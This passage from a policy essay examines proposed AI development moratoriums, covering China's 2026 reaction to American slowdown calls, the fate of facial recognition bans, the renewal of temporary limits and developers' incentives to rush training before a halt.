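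The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that today's scepticism will last. As Wiblin summarises Ord's argument, if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the dangers visible, whereas sceptics assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. In that case, support for a later limit would depend more on what the models did than on how people remembered the first pause.

### How China reacted in 2026

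The American calls for a slowdown did not persuade Chinese commentators that the Americans were acting in good faith. One reason is that Amodei, in his September essay, also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

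The Chinese telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that "no company will actually slow down." Ma thought American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going themselves. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, which gave Chinese readers little reason to doubt Ma's view.

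Ma was wrong in a narrow sense, since OpenAI had already paused some training in August. On 30 November Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week delay, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese advisers rejected the idea of a slowdown, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the speed, and suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements but without slowing innovation.

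This is only a weak test of the AI Futures Project's argument. The advisers do not speak for the government, they had two days to react, and the companies had adopted narrow delays while the US government kept its chip controls. A government-ordered halt to all American AI research would be much harder to dismiss as a commercial tactic. But if Washington combined it with tighter chip controls, Beijing could still see it as containment.

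Some Chinese officials and experts do want other kinds of limits. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own objectives. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei also praises the White House for steps towards an incident hotline with China. The two governments could evidently begin to cooperate without a moratorium, although a hotline would require far less of them than a limit on development.

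### What happened to limits on facial recognition

Facial recognition offers the best record of what follows a short moratorium on an AI technology. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling its Rekognition software to US police for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft announced the next day that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. IBM dropped its general-purpose tools at about the same time.

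All three companies faced the same protests, which may explain what looks like one company's restraint spreading to another. The ACLU and its allies had also been pressing Amazon to stop selling to governments since 2018.

Congress passed no meaningful law within the year, AI Business (2021) reported. In May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice without giving a reason, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). The halt therefore lasted much longer than planned but did not lead to the rules it was meant to allow time for.

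The moratorium's scope also became unclear. In January 2024 FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, which can analyse images in other ways besides recognising faces. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition features.

Cities and states adopted their own limits on facial recognition. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2019, and at least 16 more municipalities followed within three years, according to the digital rights group EFF. But Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023.

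| Who set the limit | What it restricted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2020 | Sales to police, for one year | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| San Francisco, 2019 | Use by police and other city agencies | Still in force, but weakened |
| California, 2019 | Police use on body cameras and other mobile devices | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Police use | Reversed in 2022, with conditions |
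| Virginia, 2021 | Use by local police | Replaced by detailed rules in 2022 |
| Vermont | Nearly all police use | Kept, with an exception from 2021 for child sex crimes |

Rising crime was the main argument for reversing the facial recognition bans. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% in two years, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Suppliers had increased their lobbying, and federal tests showed that the software had become more accurate, which weakened one of the original reasons for the bans. None of this shows that the first bans used up support for regulation, because rising crime would probably have prompted calls to loosen any limit.

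Virginia replaced its ban with narrower limits. The legislature had passed the ban with little input from the industry, and company lobbyists came prepared the following year. The replacement law allows only software that scores at least 98% in a federal accuracy test, prohibits real-time surveillance, and bars police from using a match as probable cause for a warrant. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the effort to pass the ban, called this progress but sounded unsure. She thought companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans elsewhere. The ban may have helped produce rules that the industry would otherwise have resisted, but those rules also gave the industry an alternative to offer other states.

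Bostrom's worry about work moving elsewhere fits the local bans on facial recognition well. The Markup (2021) examined 17 of these bans, and officials in six cities said loopholes still let police obtain information from the technology. Biometric Update reported that police in Austin, Texas, asked a neighbouring force with access to Clearview AI for help with face matching 13 times, and that some of the requests led to arrests.

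San Francisco voters expanded police surveillance powers in 2024 by passing Proposition E. 48Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the city's facial recognition ban is now ineffective, and quotes a privacy campaigner who is suing the city for violating it. A limit can therefore remain law long after a government stops prioritizing it, so counting surviving laws would overstate how well the first wave of bans has lasted.

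### Whether temporary limits are renewed

Extending California's ban past its expiry date required a new law. State senators had added the date when they passed the ban in 2019, and an attempt to make the ban permanent failed in 2022, according to CPO Magazine. Amazon, by contrast, needed only an announcement to extend its halt.

Congress has extended some temporary limits and let others expire. In 1998 it barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the moratorium repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. It renewed restrictions on offshore oil leasing every year from 1982, then let them lapse in 2008 after a surge in fuel prices. The 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years without renewal. These cases are too few to give a renewal rate, but they suggest that renewal depends partly on who benefits. Internet companies wanted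 the tax moratorium to continue, whereas most AI developers would probably want a training halt to end.

If a limit has a fixed expiry date, its opponents need only block a new law for it to end. Ord therefore distinguishes between a pause, after which development resumes automatically, and a moratorium, which continues until society decides to lift it. He prefers the moratorium. Most others in the debate use the words interchangeably.

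Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent. Each time the date for launching superintelligence arrived, people might postpone it again because the danger was immediate and most of the benefits would come later. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more concerned about a world where one dominant developer or an international body could set the date as it liked.

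### What developers would do if they expected a halt

A moratorium can affect development before it begins, since developers who expect one may invest less or hurry to finish work first.

Suppose a data centre will run for 60 months and spend 64% of its compute on capability research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. If there is a 20% chance of a six-month halt to that research, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 × 0.64 / 60, or about 1.3% of the data centre's lifetime compute. If there is instead a 20% chance that a halt begins after a year and never ends, the expected loss is 0.2 × 48 × 0.64 / 60, or about 10%. Both figures assume the compute has no other use, and a company that could use it to serve customers would lose less. A short halt would therefore deter little investment unless investors expected governments to renew it.

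Developers have the strongest incentive to rush work planned for just after a halt begins. Suppose a halt will run from month 6 to month 12 and exempts training runs already under way. A developer who planned a run for month 7 can avoid a five-month delay by starting one month early. For a run planned for month 11, starting five months early would avoid only a one-month delay.

If starting a run a month early is as bad for developers as starting it a month late, they will move the runs planned for the first half of the halt to before it begins and postpone the rest until it ends. If the runs were planned evenly across the six months, their average start date would not change, whereas without the rush it would slip by three months. The rushed runs would also get less preparation and safety testing.

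Nuclear testing provides the clearest evidence that a coming moratorium can cause a rush to finish work before it starts. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, 37 of them in the last seven weeks before the moratorium. Stem cell research provides some evidence that possible limits can deter work, since American output fell before researchers knew what the new president would allow.

AI companies showed no sign of holding back investment in 2026. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) complained that the companies calling for a slowdown were still accelerating their work on computing power and new models. The newspaper took this as evidence of insincerity, but the companies might also have been hurrying to get ahead of a limit, or have thought none was coming. The last explanation seems most likely, because President Trump had responded to the September calls by saying that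 "whoever wins AI, wins".

A government could keep developers from rushing to start training runs before a halt by imposing it without warning or applying it to runs already under way. But a surprise halt would leave inspectors no time to prepare, which would make the first attempt more likely to go badly.
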